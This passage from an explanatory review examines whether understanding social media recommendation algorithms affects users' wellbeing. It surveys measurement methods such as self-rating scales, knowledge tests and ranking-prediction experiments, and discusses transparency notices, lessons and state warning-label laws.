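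A feeling of control may be pleasant whether or not it is accurate. But people who believe their feed reflects their own choices have less reason to change it, and the students who believed this wanted to keep reading. Actual control matters more when a feed is doing harm, as it was for the young people with eating disorders, who needed the videos to stop. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, an interview-based study, young people defined healthy use as including the ability to disengage.

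The experiment gives no evidence that believing in the algorithm made students happier. Yuan and colleagues measured seven emotions before and after the session and found no significant change in any of them across all 68 students, but they did not compare the two groups.

### Fatigue and compulsive use

None of these studies tested what people knew about the algorithm and then followed their mood, life satisfaction or symptoms. The closest evidence comes from surveys that measured awareness alongside fatigue or compulsive use, and most of these suggest that aware people do somewhat worse or no better.

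Wang and Ding (2024) surveyed 336 Chinese students in January 2024 for *Does social identification with influencers impact social media fatigue among university students?* Students who said they were more aware of algorithms also tended to be more tired, bored or emotionally exhausted by social media, with a correlation of 0.38. Wang and Ding suggest that understanding the algorithms makes people feel helpless because they see how little they can change.

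Heavy use could explain the link equally well. More than four in ten of the students spent over five hours a day on social media, which is long enough to notice patterns in a feed and to get tired of it. Wang and Ding's model did not account for hours of use.

In *How Algorithmic Awareness Predicts Passive and Active Social Media Content Engagement Behavior*, Pierre and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2025) surveyed 990 American adults and found that greater awareness of algorithms went with more passive engagement with content, which in turn went with more active engagement. This result would be less likely if knowing about algorithms made people use social media more sparingly, but people who spend a lot of time looking at feeds may simply become more aware of the algorithms.

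*How do social and parasocial relationships on TikTok impact the well-being* (2024), a survey of 379 students by Wang and Shang, examined whether awareness of the algorithm links people's reasons for using TikTok to their compulsive use of it. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, awareness increased engagement but did not reduce fatigue. *Taming the endless scroll?*, a systematic review of research on short videos and young people, explains this pattern by suggesting that Chinese students who felt attached to an idol or feared missing out may have used their knowledge of the algorithm to get more of the content they were already drawn to.

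The same review concludes that a sense of agency over the feed seems to protect young people, but neither of the two studies it cites for this shows that learning how a feed works improves wellbeing. In one, Turkish high school students who were more mindful were also more resilient, partly because they had fewer problems with TikTok and were less lonely. In the other, 905 rural Chinese adolescents were more inclined to resist recommendations if they felt the feed threatened their autonomy.

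In *Emotional and Psychosocial Correlates of Problematic Social Media Use Among Adults*, people who agreed more with "I try to resist algorithmic influence" had slightly more problematic use (a correlation of 0.155). This is probably because people start resisting once scrolling has become a problem, rather than because resisting causes compulsive scrolling. Similarly, people on diets often weigh more than people who have never tried one.

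López-Barranco, Povedano-Díaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 238 students in Ecuador in August 2025 for *Personality, Algorithmic Awareness, and Addictive Symptoms of TikTok Use in University Students*. They found no clear link between awareness of the algorithm and symptoms of addictive use, such as spending longer on social media than intended. Personality predicted symptoms better. Students who were prone to worry or outgoing had more symptoms, and those who were conscientious or open to new experiences had fewer.

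López-Barranco and colleagues conclude that awareness is not enough to protect people from TikTok's design. They point out that endless scrolling removes the natural moments at which a person might decide to stop, so knowledge may never come into play. This is plausible, but a survey that finds no link can't establish it, because helpful and harmful effects could cancel out. If knowledge affects wellbeing both through a sense of control and through resignation, the overall effect is

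$$\text{effect} = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are how strongly knowledge affects control and resignation, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are how strongly each of those affects wellbeing. With invented values of 0.3 for every step except the last, which is −0.3 because resignation makes people feel worse, the result is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. Lessons that taught people how to act on their knowledge might then help considerably, even though awareness alone went with no benefit.

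Even without any harmful effect, a survey would need nearly 1,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a link of 0.09. Pierre and Oeldorf-Hirsch had a sample of about that size, but they studied engagement, not wellbeing. Researchers could normally combine small surveys instead, but *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?* (Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum, 2025), a review of the field, found that researchers define and measure people's understanding of algorithms in very different ways.

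## How to measure what users understand

Researchers may measure how well people understand their feeds through self-ratings, tests, interviews, comparisons with records of the feed, or predictions about how posts will rank. The same person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Rating one's own awareness

Zarouali, Boerman and de Vreese developed the algorithmic media content awareness (AMCA) scale in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?* (2021) and tested it for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. People read 13 statements about how algorithms choose content and rate their awareness of each from 1 ("not at all aware") to 5 ("completely aware"). Researchers insert the platform's name into the statements and average each person's ratings. The table paraphrases one statement on each of the scale's four topics, as listed in *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version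 of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness* (Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş, 2024).

| Topic | Statements | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | 4 | Algorithms show other people different content from mine |
| Automated decisions | 3 | Algorithms need no human judgement to decide what to show me |
| Interplay of people and algorithms | 3 | What algorithms recommend depends on my behaviour online |
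| Ethics | 3 | What algorithms recommend can reflect human prejudices and stereotypes |

Researchers usually measure the reliability of such a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who rate one statement highly also rate the others highly. In the original study, it was between 0.89 and 0.92 for the four topics. Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş found 0.74 to 0.81 for the topics and 0.90 for the whole scale among 414 Turkish students, and Fang and Jin found 0.91 among 885 people in China. The scale is still in use. Karakoç Keskin and Demirel (2025), for instance, tried it on Netflix, Instagram and YouTube in *Turkish Adaptation of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness Scale*.

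These are good figures, but they describe consistency and not accuracy. Alpha is roughly

$$\alpha \approx \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

where $k$ is the number of statements and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between any two of them. Thirteen statements with an average correlation of 0.45 give 0.91. Nothing in the formula depends on whether anyone's rating is right. People who overrate themselves probably do so on every statement, which pushes alpha up.

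All 13 statements also describe things that algorithms are supposed to do, so reading them can create the awareness that the scale is meant to measure. Someone who has never thought about the matter may read "Algorithms are used to recommend online content to me", find it obvious and choose "completely aware". No sample statement covers whether a behaviour leads to more or fewer similar posts, so a person can be completely aware that recommendations depend on their behaviour and still believe that arguing with a post keeps similar posts away.

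Fang and Jin also asked people, in a single question, whether they had heard about algorithm technology and its use on popular platforms. The answers correlated with the 13-statement average at 0.57. This doesn't confirm that the 13 statements measure knowledge, because people rated themselves both times, and confident people would give high ratings both times whatever they knew.

Personality could distort studies that use the scale to examine wellbeing. In the same survey, people prone to anxiety and low mood rated their awareness lower (a correlation of −0.23), although this link disappeared once Fang and Jin accounted for other traits, age, gender and education. Such people also tend to report worse wellbeing, so a survey that ignored personality could link awareness to better wellbeing simply because these people rated their own awareness lower.

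*Survey Questionnaires and the Measurement of Algorithmic Awareness in Social Research*, a review of these methods, lists overconfidence and the wish to look well informed as the main problems with self-ratings. Some evidence also suggests that self-ratings tell us little about behaviour. In *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, young people made quick choices among options, some of which had a recommendation label. Those who rated themselves as more aware of algorithmic influence followed the labels about as often as everyone else (a correlation of −0.04). This is weak evidence about knowledge, though, because a person in a hurry may follow a label despite knowing what it is for.

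### Questions with right answers

Researchers can test users' knowledge rather than ask them to rate it. In 2019, communication researchers built an algorithm literacy scale with German internet users, starting from 46 questions and keeping 22. Eleven cover awareness of where algorithms are used. In the original set, for example, people had to say whether algorithms played a part in product recommendations, weather forecasts and printed magazines. The right answer for printed magazines was no. The other 11 cover knowledge of how algorithms work. The researchers dropped one candidate for this group, the false statement "It is always indicated when an algorithm is used", because nearly everyone got it right.

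Respondents could answer "I don't know", which counted as wrong. The 1,041 people in the second round averaged 6.2 out of 11 on awareness and 5.1 on knowledge. The reliability figures, which researchers interpret much like alpha, were 0.86 for awareness and 0.80 for knowledge.

A question that everyone answers correctly can't show who knows more. In the first round, 97 percent of people knew that algorithms do not use our dreams as data, so that question was dropped too. The most obvious question about feeds, whether users' interactions affect what a platform later recommends to them, has the same problem. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users, and the vast majority believed that they do. A smaller majority believed that their interactions also affect other people's recommendations, so asking about that is more useful.

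The German researchers handled difficulty with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \delta$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, $\theta$ is how much the person knows and $\delta$ is how hard the question is. The awareness questions ranged in difficulty from −1.44 (easiest) to 1.26 (hardest), and the average person scored 0.33. That person has about an 85 percent chance of getting the easiest question right and a 28 percent chance on the hardest. Because the model estimates a person's knowledge separately from a question's difficulty, researchers can replace an outdated question and still compare new scores with old ones, as long as they have measured the new question's difficulty.

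Willingness to guess distorts these scores. Someone who flipped a coin on 11 true-or-false questions would average 5.5, which is higher than the actual average on the knowledge part. Cautious people who choose "I don't know" score lower on average than people who know no more but guess. Men scored slightly higher than women on both parts, which could be partly because they were more willing to guess. Differences in confidence could similarly explain some of the gender gap in the Norwegian self-ratings.

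A test's wording can also distort scores. The Dutch survey by Zarouali and colleagues used five statements, such as "algorithms can solve every problem in society", and all five were false. A person who distrusts everything and answers "false" throughout therefore gets full marks. One of the five was that algorithms are completely independent of human influence, which is easy to confuse with the AMCA statement that they need no human judgement to choose content. A person can consistently reject the first and accept the second, since people design systems that then choose posts without them. But a respondent who reads quickly could agree with both, earning a top rating on the AMCA and a wrong answer on the Dutch test.

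The correct answers can also change over time. Two of the Dutch statements were that algorithms reason as well as humans and that they will replace human workers in the media. Calling them false was safer in 2019 than it is now. The problem is worse for feeds because companies change their ranking weights. A test written in 2023 might have counted "visiting someone's profile strongly raises their posts" as true for X, but X's 2026 ranking gives profile clicks no weight.

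The German researchers added scenarios to check that their general test reflected practical understanding. In one, a woman has just watched a music video by a German folk singer on YouTube with autoplay on, and participants choose whether the next video will be by the same singer or by a male American rapper. People who scored higher on the test chose the singer more often. The review of survey methods favours questions like this because a concrete situation is easier to judge than an abstract term. But the scoring assumes that YouTube would stay with the singer, which the researchers could have checked with a few test accounts.

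The scale covers the whole internet, including search engines, smart speakers and online shopping, so it measures fairly little about feeds. Scores rose with education (correlations of about 0.33) but hardly at all with time online (0.09). Education may be linked to wellbeing for many other reasons, so any study using a test like this has to account for it before attributing differences in wellbeing to knowledge.

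### Asking people to explain

In an interview, people describe in their own words how they think their feed works, and the researcher looks for patterns. Most of what we know about folk theories comes from this method. A questionnaire could not have replaced it, because nobody would have thought to list the belief that a feed has a fixed number of places for friends.

Interviews also reveal beliefs that don't fit together. Kim and colleagues interviewed a young adult who was very satisfied with their news feed and said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content", but who also thought advertising might influence the algorithm. A test would have marked one belief wrong and the other right, and a self-rating would have recorded a confident user. The interview shows that this person feels in charge of their feed but has noticed a limit to that control. Many people probably see their feeds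 the same way.

Interviews are hard to turn into numbers. A sample of twenty people is too small to show how understanding relates to mood, and a talkative participant can seem to know more than a quiet one. Interviewers can also create the awareness they are trying to record, since asking "How do you think the algorithm chooses your posts?" reveals that an algorithm exists. The Facebook researchers in 2013 avoided this by asking whether an imaginary friend's post would appear in the feed.

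Researchers can score people's explanations of a feed if they know how it ranks posts. Popowski and colleagues asked people to describe a ranking rule in writing, and two team members rated each description from 0 (no match with the real rule) to 3 (complete match). The two raters agreed closely. But the team knew the rules because they had written them, and nobody outside Meta or TikTok has that knowledge of those companies' feeds.

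### Checking beliefs against a person's own data

*PILOT* (2025), a paper on new ways for people to steer their feeds, notes that it is often hard to observe how users' behaviour affects later recommendations. Downloaded histories show part of this effect. Researchers can ask people what share of their feed comes from accounts they follow, which subjects come up most, or how often they like something, and then compare the answers with their histories. In the donated TikTok histories, followed accounts supplied only 30 percent of the videos in even the most personalized feeds, so a user who guessed that most of their feed came from people they follow would have been far off.

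The score is the difference between a user's guess and the record, as in studies that compare estimated screen time with phone logs. This measures what users know about their own feeds, which no general test can do. It also suits people who know their feed well but lack the words to describe it.

The record doesn't show why videos appear in a feed, so it can't confirm a belief such as "I get so many cooking videos because I like them all". To test that belief, the person would have to run a small experiment on their own account. They could pick two subjects they enjoy equally, flip a coin to choose which one to like and which one only to watch, and check after two weeks whether the feed has shifted. Random variation in feeds would obscure the result for one person, but the results from a few hundred people would show whose predictions tended to be right.

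The records are also incomplete. TikTok's files left out most likes made through its website, so a user who correctly remembered liking dozens of videos there would seem mistaken. People who agree to share their viewing history may also be more interested in algorithms than those who refuse.

### Predicting what a ranking will do

Popowski and colleagues measured understanding by having people predict how a feed would rank posts. They recruited 1,250 Americans through two websites that pay people to take part in research. They assigned each person one of 25 ranking rules, about 50 people to a rule, without telling them which one.

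In the exposure stage, participants studied a feed of political Twitter posts for at least a minute, with counts of likes, replies, retweets and views. The feed began with 12 posts, half from the top eighth of the ranking and half from the bottom eighth, and a banner explained that people would be unlikely to see the bottom posts. Participants could add more posts. In the training stage, they saw ten pairs of new posts, chose which post in each pair the rule would rank higher, and were told whether they were right. In the test, they did the same for 30 more pairs without feedback. They earned ten cents for every correct answer beyond 15, the average score from guessing.

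The researchers expected people to succeed only if a rule met three conditions. It had to be available, meaning familiar enough to come to mind when people looked at the posts; compact, meaning a single concept; and aligned, meaning the system applied the concept as people would.

| Rule for placing a post higher | Familiar | Single concept | Applied as people would |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likes | yes | yes | yes |
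| Better writing, as judged by a language model | yes | yes | yes |
| More commas among its punctuation marks | no | yes | yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | yes | no | yes |
| More likes, with some posts swapped at random | yes | yes | no |

People chose correctly 85 percent of the time for the five rules that met all three conditions and 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, for the other 20. Accuracy was 79.6 percent for the hardest of the five and 61.6 percent for the easiest of the other 20. Meeting only one or two conditions made no detectable difference.

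How well people could predict a ranking rule didn't depend on how complicated the software was. Almost nobody worked out the rule that counted commas, though it takes only one line of code. People could predict the rule that judged writing quality, which requires a large language model, because they have their own sense of good writing. Ranking by likes alone was significantly easier to predict than any other rule.

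The hard part was finding the rule, not applying it. People whose written description fully matched the rule got 97.5 percent of pairs right, and people whose description was completely wrong got 55 percent. But only 133 of the 1,250 described their rule well, and 125 of those had one of the five predictable rules. (That is about half of the people with such a rule. The paper gives 61 percent, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

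### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some people scored high without finding the rule. Many who had to find the likes rule thought that retweets, replies or views counted too. They scored just as well, because in the pairs they saw, the post with more likes always had more of everything else. One participant, whose rule combined likes, retweets and views, put the shorter post first and got 87 percent right. In all, 8 percent of participants scored 80 percent or more but gave a description that matched their rule weakly or not at all.

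An earlier version of the experiment had the same problem. People did better than chance on a rule that divided likes by views, although the theory predicted they wouldn't. The researchers found that participants were using other rules that happened to give the same answers, and accuracy fell when posts were chosen for which the rules gave different answers. The researchers dropped the likes-by-views rule from the final experiment, partly for this reason and partly because a mixture of two signals was hard to classify. They describe some of the remaining mixtures as "quite contrived". The gap between 85 and 54 percent is real, but it would therefore be less clear-cut with a random selection of rules.

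A prediction test for real feeds should also use pairs of posts for which rival theories lead to different predictions. For example, to test whether someone knows that comments can outweigh likes, a pair must include one post with many likes and few comments and another with few likes and many comments. A pair in which one post has more of both can't test this.

### What this implies for Instagram or TikTok

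Most large platforms rank posts by a mixture of signals, and people in the experiment could not work out mixtures. Popowski and colleagues therefore expect many real feeds to be hard to predict. Viewing time makes prediction harder still, because people in the experiment succeeded only with familiar signals, and no post shows how long others looked at it.

Real mixtures of signals may be easier to understand than the ones in the experiment. A rule that subtracts 20 times the retweets from the likes goes against what people expect. Platforms mostly add their signals up, and the researchers accept that people can group likes, views and retweets under the idea of "engagement". A user with that idea would correctly predict that a post everyone is responding to will rise. But without knowing the weights, they couldn't predict the ranking when the signals conflict, as in the worked example of the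 friend's photo and the provocative post.

People also seem to assume that engagement affects a feed whether or not it does. Among participants whose rule had nothing to do with engagement, 44 percent thought that it did. On Facebook this assumption would usually be right, so some of the people who correctly say that likes and comments affect their feed may be repeating it, and would say the same of a feed that ignored both.

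The experiment differs from using a real feed in several other ways. Everyone with the same rule had the same ranking, regardless of who they were. All the posts were about politics, which probably made differences in tone easier to spot. Each pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, whereas the posts a user might compare in a real feed all ranked near the top. The rule never changed, and participants had about 20 minutes with it and ten rounds of immediate feedback. Real users' longer experience would help them learn how their feed ranks posts, but no platform gives them this kind of feedback, and the lack of it would make learning harder.

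The most important difference is that nothing participants did affected the feed. They learned to predict which post would rank higher, but someone who wants a better feed needs to predict what will happen if they comment, linger or press "not interested". The researchers suggest testing this next. Researchers could show people a post and an action and ask whether the feed will then contain more posts like it, fewer, or about the same. The right answers could come from pairs of test accounts or, for X, from running the company's published ranking model.

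### Scoring a prediction test

Suppose Ana and Ben each take a test of 30 pairs. Ana gets 24 right and Ben gets 17. A person who knew nothing would get about 15 right by guessing, so Ben's score of 57 percent doesn't mean he knows 57 percent of the material.

The usual correction assumes that people either know an answer or toss a coin. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and $k$ is the share that the person knew, then $p = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)$, and so

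$$k = 2p - 1$$

For Ana, this gives 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60, as if she knew 18 answers and guessed the other 12, getting six right. For Ben, it gives 0.13, as if he knew four and guessed 26.

People who guess every answer can still score well by luck, but only about 5 percent would get 20 or more right out of 30. A score of 20 is therefore a reasonable cutoff for saying that someone probably knows something. About 29 percent of guessers would do at least as well as Ben, and fewer than one in a thousand would do as well as Ana.

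Suppose both rate their understanding of the feed at 4 out of 5, which is three quarters of the way up the scale.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 30 | 24 | 17 |
| Score corrected for guessing | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Self-rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Self-rating minus score | 0.15 | 0.62 |

A survey based on self-ratings would show Ana and Ben as equally knowledgeable. The test shows that Ana overrates herself slightly and Ben overrates himself greatly. But subtracting test scores from self-ratings is a crude measure, since people who choose 4 out of 5 don't mean that they know 75 percent of the answers. It's better to ask people after the test how many pairs they think they got right. If Ana and Ben both say 24, Ana is right and Ben is seven too high.

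A very low score probably reflects a firm but wrong belief, because guessing produces ten or fewer correct answers only about 5 percent of the time. A person who gets eight right may believe, for example, that angry comments keep similar posts away. Adding up scores for different actions can hide such beliefs. Someone who gets 12 of 15 right on viewing time and 3 of 15 on comments has a total of 15 and looks like a guesser, though they understand one signal well and have the other backwards. Researchers should report a score for each action and ask enough questions about each one to make that possible.

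A test of thirty pairs can distinguish someone who knows the rule from someone who doesn't, but it ranks people poorly. Ben's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent, and halving that range would take about 120 pairs. This imprecision also makes overconfidence hard to judge. *Do opinion leaders know more?* surveyed 2,022 Germans, who answered nine statements on agricultural issues and then guessed how well they had done. About 70 percent thought they had done better than at least half the population. The paper warns that this pattern alone doesn't establish the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that people who know least overestimate themselves most. On a short test, some people score low through bad luck, so their accurate opinion of themselves looks like overconfidence.

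The gap between people's self-ratings and their test scores can also mislead researchers who use it to explain another outcome. *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* found that overconfident people were more likely to visit unreliable health websites. When the researchers entered self-ratings and test scores as separate variables, low scores accounted for the link and self-ratings made no difference. Studies of feeds and mood should do the same, because researchers might otherwise attribute to overconfidence an effect that comes only from a lack of knowledge.

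### A study that measures everything together

Nobody has yet measured algorithm awareness, algorithm knowledge and effect awareness in the same people while also tracking their mood, although the instruments to do so exist.

| Kind of knowledge | What participants do | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm awareness | Say whether every post by an account they follow will appear, and whether a friend with the same follows will see the same feed | The platform's published description |
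| Algorithm knowledge | Predict what 30 actions will do to a feed, ten each for viewing, commenting and pressing "not interested" | Pairs of test accounts |
| Effect awareness | Predict how they will feel after different kinds of use, such as scrolling at night or messaging friends | Their own mood reports |

For three weeks, participants would report their mood and recent use six times a day. They would take the three tests afterwards, so that the questions couldn't influence the first mood reports. Students in the Dutch school studies answered between 58 and 77 percent of such surveys. At those rates, each participant here would give 73 to 97 answers, and the estimated link between one person's use and mood could be off by about 0.2 in either direction. Researchers therefore couldn't tell most participants whether their belief about themselves was correct. They could, however, find out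 whether people who say that scrolling lowers their mood have, on average, worse moods after scrolling than people who say it doesn't.

Like the surveys of awareness and fatigue, this would show only correlations. To test for a causal effect, the researchers could randomly assign some people to a lesson on how feeds respond to users' behavior and others to an equally long lesson on something unrelated, such as editing photos. They would then track everyone's mood for another three weeks to see whether it changed more in the first group. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in education and temperament.

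The researchers would also have to repeat the tests after the lesson, because if scores didn't rise, an unchanged mood wouldn't show whether understanding helps. They should ask for participants' feed histories too, since scores might rise while the feeds stay the same, either because people didn't act on what they had learned or because the platform's controls didn't work. Both groups would take the same tests, and the questions might teach the comparison group something, which would make the lesson look slightly less useful than it is.

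To test whether knowledge of the feed and knowledge of oneself depend on each other, the researchers could split each group again and give half of its members a summary of their own mood reports. If people who got both the lesson and the summary improved by more than the gains from the lesson alone and the summary alone combined, each kind of knowledge would be making the other more useful.

The obstacle is the number of people the study needs. If a person's average mood is as stable over time as it was among the Dutch students (a correlation of 0.73), the two-group comparison needs about 1,500 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting an improvement of 0.06, the effect of leaving Facebook for five extra weeks in 2020, would take about 4,000 people. Testing whether the two kinds of knowledge strengthen each other takes about four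 times as many people as detecting a simple effect of the same size.

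## What explanations, lessons and warning labels change

Platforms, campaigners and lawmakers are already trying to inform users. Instagram explains why it recommends some posts, campaigners press schools to teach children about algorithms, and four American states have passed laws requiring mental health warnings. Any of these measures could improve people's knowledge without changing their behaviour, and even a change in behaviour might not make them feel better. Most of the evidence is about knowledge, and much of that comes from people saying they have learned something.

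### Notices beside recommended posts

Instagram, LinkedIn and some other platforms show a short notice beside a recommended post, giving a reason for the recommendation. In *Exploring social media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) asked 515 American adults to submit screenshots or descriptions of such notices from their own feeds. Most of the notices referred to the user's own behaviour, the activity of people in their network, or the post being sponsored.

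A notice about the user's own behaviour can correct a wrong belief. Someone who thinks that arguing with a post keeps similar posts away might learn otherwise if the next one comes with a note that it appears because of their comment. But notices appear only beside posts that the system chose, so they can't show which posts the user kept away by scrolling past quickly or pressing "not interested". In the 2013 Facebook study, people were surprised by the posts they had been missing.

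A short notice also leaves out most of the reasons a post was shown. In the worked example of the friend's photo and the provocative post, a notice could accurately give the user's past comments as the reason for showing the provocative post. The user might then conclude that they only need to stop commenting. But even with no chance of a comment, the post would score 0.44, mostly from predicted viewing, and still beat the photo's 0.30.

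*Behind the Feed* (2026) classifies these notices by where they appear, how easy they are to reach, how specific they are and whether they give the user anything to do. It deliberately leaves open whether the explanations accurately describe how the feed ranks posts, which outsiders would struggle to check without the platform's models. Accuracy still matters, because a notice that gave the wrong reason for a ranking would mislead users.

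In their written answers, the people Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues surveyed criticized algorithms and wanted more transparency. The notices may have left them unsatisfied, but the survey had no comparison group, so they might have said the same about a feed without notices. Having to find a notice and take a picture of it also makes people pay more attention to it than they normally would.

An older experiment, reported in *Explanations as Mechanisms for Supporting Algorithmic Transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018), compared different explanations of Facebook's feed. All of them made participants more aware of how the system worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less useful for judging whether the feed's choices were correct or sensible. This is unsurprising, since knowing that Facebook counts likes doesn't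 tell people whether it has ranked a cousin's wedding photos too low. The experiment measured participants' own beliefs and judgements, so it doesn't show whether they could have predicted how a comment would affect the feed.

Explanations may also help some people more than others. *The Effects of Explainability and User Control on Algorithmic Transparency* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the effect of explanations and controls depends on how much people already understand about algorithms. Notices would widen the gaps by age and education that the surveys found if they mostly help people who already understand feeds, and narrow those gaps if they mostly help beginners.

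### Lessons about how feeds work

A lesson can explain more than a notice. *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrcin et al., 2024) reviewed 169 works, published between 2000 and 2023, on how people come to understand algorithms. Trials that teach people how a feed works and then check both their feed and their mood are much harder to find. The 2013 Facebook study came fairly close, but it had no comparison group and did not measure wellbeing.

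Teaching young people only that algorithms exist would probably achieve little, because most say they already know. *Breaking the Algorithm*, a report by the American nonprofit Mental Health America and a team of young people, includes an August 2024 survey of 919 people aged 13 to 25. In it, 87.7 percent said they were aware of the algorithms that platforms use to choose their feed, and 86.9 percent were aware of features designed to keep them on the platform longer. Only 41.4 percent felt in control of how much time they spent there. At least 45 percent therefore knew about these features and still did not feel in control.

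Mental Health America concludes that knowing about manipulative design doesn't by itself enable people to resist it. The figures fit that conclusion, but the same figures could appear if people learned about infinite scroll because they had trouble stopping. Respondents came through Instagram and the charity's partners, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people their age, and more of them may have been worried about their own use.

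Young people in the project's focus groups described problems that a lesson on awareness wouldn't solve. One had used the "not interested" button to filter harmful content and couldn't tell whether it did anything. Others lost track of time watching short videos and noticed only when it was dark. The project recommends that schools teach self-regulation as well as how algorithms affect people, and that they start earlier. It also recommends that platforms explain how users' actions influence their feeds. These recommendations are sensible, but the survey can't show that following them would help.

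Knowledge may do more when it comes with a reason to act. Galla and colleagues tested this in *Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (2021), which reports two experiments with 2,733 American high school students. Some students read a conventional message about the benefits of using social media less. Others read one that presented controlling their use as a matter of autonomy and social justice, a way to refuse to let companies manipulate them. This second message made the companies the authority to resist, a role that usually falls to the adults who warn teenagers about their phones.

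In both experiments, the second message made students more motivated to control their use than the conventional message or no message did. In the second experiment, students who had read that message were also more aware of addictive design three months later. Girls responded more strongly than boys.

A gain in awareness that lasts three months is a good result for a short reading exercise. But Mental Health America's survey suggests that people who are motivated to change their behaviour often don't. The exercise also may or may not have made the students feel better. A teenager who has learned to see scrolling as a defeat by a technology company might scroll less, or might scroll as much as before and feel worse about it.

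A little arithmetic shows why a lesson's effect on mood would be hard to detect even if everything worked. If a lesson affects mood only by raising knowledge, which changes what people do, which changes how they feel, its effect is roughly the product of the steps:

$$d_{\text{mood}} = d_{\text{knowledge}} \times b_{\text{action}} \times b_{\text{mood}}$$

Here $d_{\text{knowledge}}$ is how far the lesson raises knowledge in standard deviations, $b_{\text{action}}$ is how strongly knowledge changes behaviour, and $b_{\text{mood}}$ is how strongly that behaviour changes mood. With invented values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, the lesson improves mood by 0.045 standard deviations, less than people gained by leaving Facebook for five extra weeks in 2020. A trial would need about 7,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect, on the same assumptions that gave 1,500 for an improvement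 of 0.1. A trial with a few school classes would almost certainly find no effect on mood, which would be very weak evidence about whether the lesson was any good. The lesson's effects on knowledge and behaviour would be much easier to measure.

Companies also offer their own lessons. In a lawsuit against Minnesota, NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists many of them, including Meta's guides for parents and TikTok's "Well-being Missions", which are meant to help people form balanced habits. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, TikTok and X, lists these materials to argue that the state doesn't need to require warnings, but their existence isn't evidence that anyone has learned from them.

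### Labels that predict a feeling

Explanations and lessons about algorithms barely change people's awareness of how feeds affect them. A label could address this directly by telling people, before they open something, how it is likely to make them feel. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (2025), Christopher Kelly and Tali Sharot labelled search results to show whether each page was likely to improve the reader's mood, worsen it or make no difference. People who saw the labels were more likely to choose pages marked as good for their mood, and those who had read such pages reported better moods afterwards.

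This study is unusual in covering both what people did and how they felt, but there are two reasons to be careful about applying its results to feeds. First, people told to expect a better mood may feel better partly by suggestion, so the labels could seem to work even if their predictions were poor. Second, people searching the web choose which page to open, whereas on TikTok the next video is already playing, so a label would have to get people to leave a video they had started watching.

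Kelly and Sharot also found that the influence runs both ways. People who read more negative pages felt worse, and people who felt worse went on to read more negative pages. However, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* that Kelly and Sharot's browsing data left out social media and messaging.

The newer study recorded a screenshot every five seconds from the phones of 145 adults for up to a year, collecting 111 million images. Participants also completed questionnaires on depression and anxiety every two weeks. Software rated how pleasant or unpleasant each image was, and how calm or exciting. When a person's screen had been more negative than usual for them, they tended to report more depressive symptoms on the next questionnaire. The link was strongest for content that was both negative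 and calm, such as something bleak but not shocking. People whose screens were generally more negative than other people's were no more depressed.

A label with a fixed meaning, such as "this post is negative", may be the wrong design because a change from the person's own normal seems to be what matters. People also differed widely in how they responded. The average effect of more pleasant content on depression scores was −0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.74 between people. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, a more negative screen than usual would go with more symptoms in about 58 percent of people and fewer in about 42 percent, so a label based on the average would be wrong for the second group.

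That calculation depends on an estimate of how much people differ, which is much less certain than the average. The study was also observational, so a bad fortnight may have led people to gloomier content. The software rated images by their visual qualities, so it could rate a cheerful photograph as pleasant even if the caption was about a death. Still, the result matches the experience sampling studies of teenagers, which found different effects in different people.

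Some users already put warnings on distressing posts. *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media* (2025) reports on interviews with 15 users about these warnings. Participants generally liked them but had a limited understanding of how to use them, and people who post struggled to decide when a warning was needed. Platforms also handle warnings inconsistently, so a person who has learned what a warning means on one app may misread it on another.

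### What state warning laws require

In 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, called for warnings on social media like those on tobacco. According to Tech Policy Press' *State mandated social media warning labels open new front in battle*, he cited tobacco studies in which labels raised awareness and changed behaviour, and a survey on Latino youth in which 76 percent of those asked said that a warning from his office would lead them to restrict or supervise their children's time on these platforms. The tobacco studies were about a very different product, and the survey recorded what people thought they would do.

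Minnesota, Colorado, California and New York have since passed warning label laws, which differ in who must see the label and how much of its wording lawmakers specified.

| State | What the label covers | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Health effects of social media, for minors | A federal judge blocked the law in November 2025, and an appeal is pending |
| Minnesota | Mental health symptoms, diet, sleep and body image, for all users | Took effect on 1 July 2026, but the state agreed not to enforce it at first |
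| California | Mental health harms to young users | Due to start on 1 January 2027; NetChoice has sued |
| New York | Harms to users under 18, with the wording left to officials | Due to start on 1 January 2027; NetChoice has sued |

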